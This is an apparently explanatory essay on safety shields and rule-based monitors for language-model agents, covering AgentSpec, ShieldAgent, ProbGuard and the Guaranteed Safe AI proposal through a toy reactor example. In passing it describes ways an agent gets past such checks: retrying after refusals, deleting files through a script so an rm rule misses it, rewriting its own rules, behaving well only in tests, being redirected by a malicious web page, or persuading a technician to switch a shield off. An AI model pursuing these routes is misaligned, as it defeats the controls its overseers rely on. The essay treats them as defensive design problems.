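A recall of 71 percent means that o1's rules missed 29 of every 100 dangerous cases. Even 90 percent recall would be far from a winning strategy if the agent keeps trying. If each unsafe attempt independently had a 10 percent chance of getting past the rules, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65 percent. It may be higher for an agent that looks for another way to finish its task after each refusal.

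Schneider identified the main weakness of rules like these long before language models. A rule against sending messages works only if its author has found every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. In AgentSpec, a condition can test for destructive commands such as *rm*, which deletes files. But an agent can also delete a file from inside a Python script, which a rule that looks only for *rm* would miss. The agent must also be unable to rewrite the rules, which is a concern when it has permission to edit files and run code.

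*ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a system that checks each proposed action against written safety policies. It organises the policies into groups of logical rules, called circuits. Another agent plans how to check whether each statement in the relevant rules is true, uses tools to carry out the checks, and stores successful plans for later cases. This approach can handle statements such as "this message reveals private information", which no simple test can decide. But the logic is only as reliable as the truth values it receives, just as a filter on a robot is only as reliable as its encoder. The accompanying benchmark contains 3,110 cases.

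Both systems check the agent's next action based on what has happened so far. This is enough when every violation requires a final action by the agent that the rules can block. For example, if the agent must not send an email after reading a secret file, the monitor can wait to intervene until the agent tries to send one.

A rule that forbids only actions that cause harm directly is not enough when something else can complete the harm. Suppose an agent deletes the only backup of a database. A rule against losing live data permits this, because the database is still there. If the disk then fails, all the data is lost, and the agent has no action to prevent it. In the avoidance game, every state without a backup is lost, so the permissive strategy forbids deleting the last backup. An administrator can write a separate rule to protect backups, but that is solving this part of the game by hand.

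*ProbGuard* (2025) predicts violations further ahead. It groups situations into abstract states and learns from the agent's behaviour how likely the agent is to move from one state to another. It can intervene when the probability of a later violation becomes too high. In tests with robots and self-driving cars, it improved safety while preserving task performance.

This is still a forecast rather than a solution of the game, because it estimates where the agent will probably go and not what it can guarantee. The difference would matter if the reactor's agent proposed to run the plant at level 2:

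| Method | What it considers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the next action | whether a meltdown can follow at once | permits it, since the heat goes to 3 or 4 |
| Forecast from past behaviour | how often similar runs ended in a meltdown | may permit it if past runs ended well |
| Avoidance game | whether the environment can force a meltdown later | blocks it |

A forecast can also become outdated if somebody replaces the language model or if a malicious web page changes the agent's behavior. Solving the game requires no assumptions about the agent's habits, but it does require a complete list of the environment's possible responses.

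### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and others proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Producing one requires three components:

- A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its environment.
- A *safety specification* is the property that the system has to satisfy.
- A *verifier* provides a proof, or some comparable assurance, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

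The shielded reactor has all three. Its world model is the table of heat levels, its specification is that level 5 never occurs, and the verifier only has to check that {0, 1, 2} is closed. The proposal extends this approach to AI systems in general.

The best argument for it is that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, as with the reactor's winning region. Schneider describes a precedent, proof-carrying code, where a program comes with a proof that it obeys a security policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. A very capable AI could similarly supply a controller with a proof. People would then have to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but not the AI. Testing can't provide the same assurance, because an AI may behave well in every test and differently in use.

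The obvious objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the open world. The proposal calls for a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much. For an agent that answers email, the environment includes the people who read its messages. If the model allows any reader to respond to any message in any way, every message can lead to harm, and the agent can win only by sending nothing. Ruling out some responses requires knowing that they cannot occur. The specification is no easier to write, since nobody can say which states of a mail server amount to manipulating a reader.

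Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that the model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. For example, to guarantee that an agent never deletes the last copy of a file, a designer has to model the storage system but not the users. This is a good answer for narrow specifications, but it doesn't help with a broad one such as "causes no serious harm", where almost anything may be relevant.

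Another reply is to learn the model and measure its errors, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do. Their method needs many trials of every action in every state, and the probabilities must stay the same throughout. Games and some machines can meet these conditions, but people cannot because they remember the previous trial.

The model could also improve while the agent is working. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn predictive models that can be formally analysed, so that they can detect and correct departures from their specifications. The paper proposes a research programme rather than a finished system. Detection may also come too late, as it would for the missing move in the reactor's table.

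*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution and later updates. For the reactor, one missing transition out of 18 was enough to allow a meltdown.

The work on learned shields comes closest to the proposal. The shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine a learned world model, a specification in temporal logic and a proof that holds with a stated confidence. But they protect agents in games and small simulations. The largest environment that Heck and colleagues tested has about 87,000 states, while a plant with 40 valves has a trillion. The rule systems for language-model agents work in much more open settings, but they have no world model and therefore no guarantee.

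For now, a designer can combine the two by shielding the dangerous equipment instead of the whole agent. A language model could help operate the reactor, read any document and talk to anyone, as long as each of its commands to the control rods and pumps passed through a shield. The core would then be safe even if somebody tricked the model into sending commands that would melt it, provided the model could not persuade a technician to switch the shield off.
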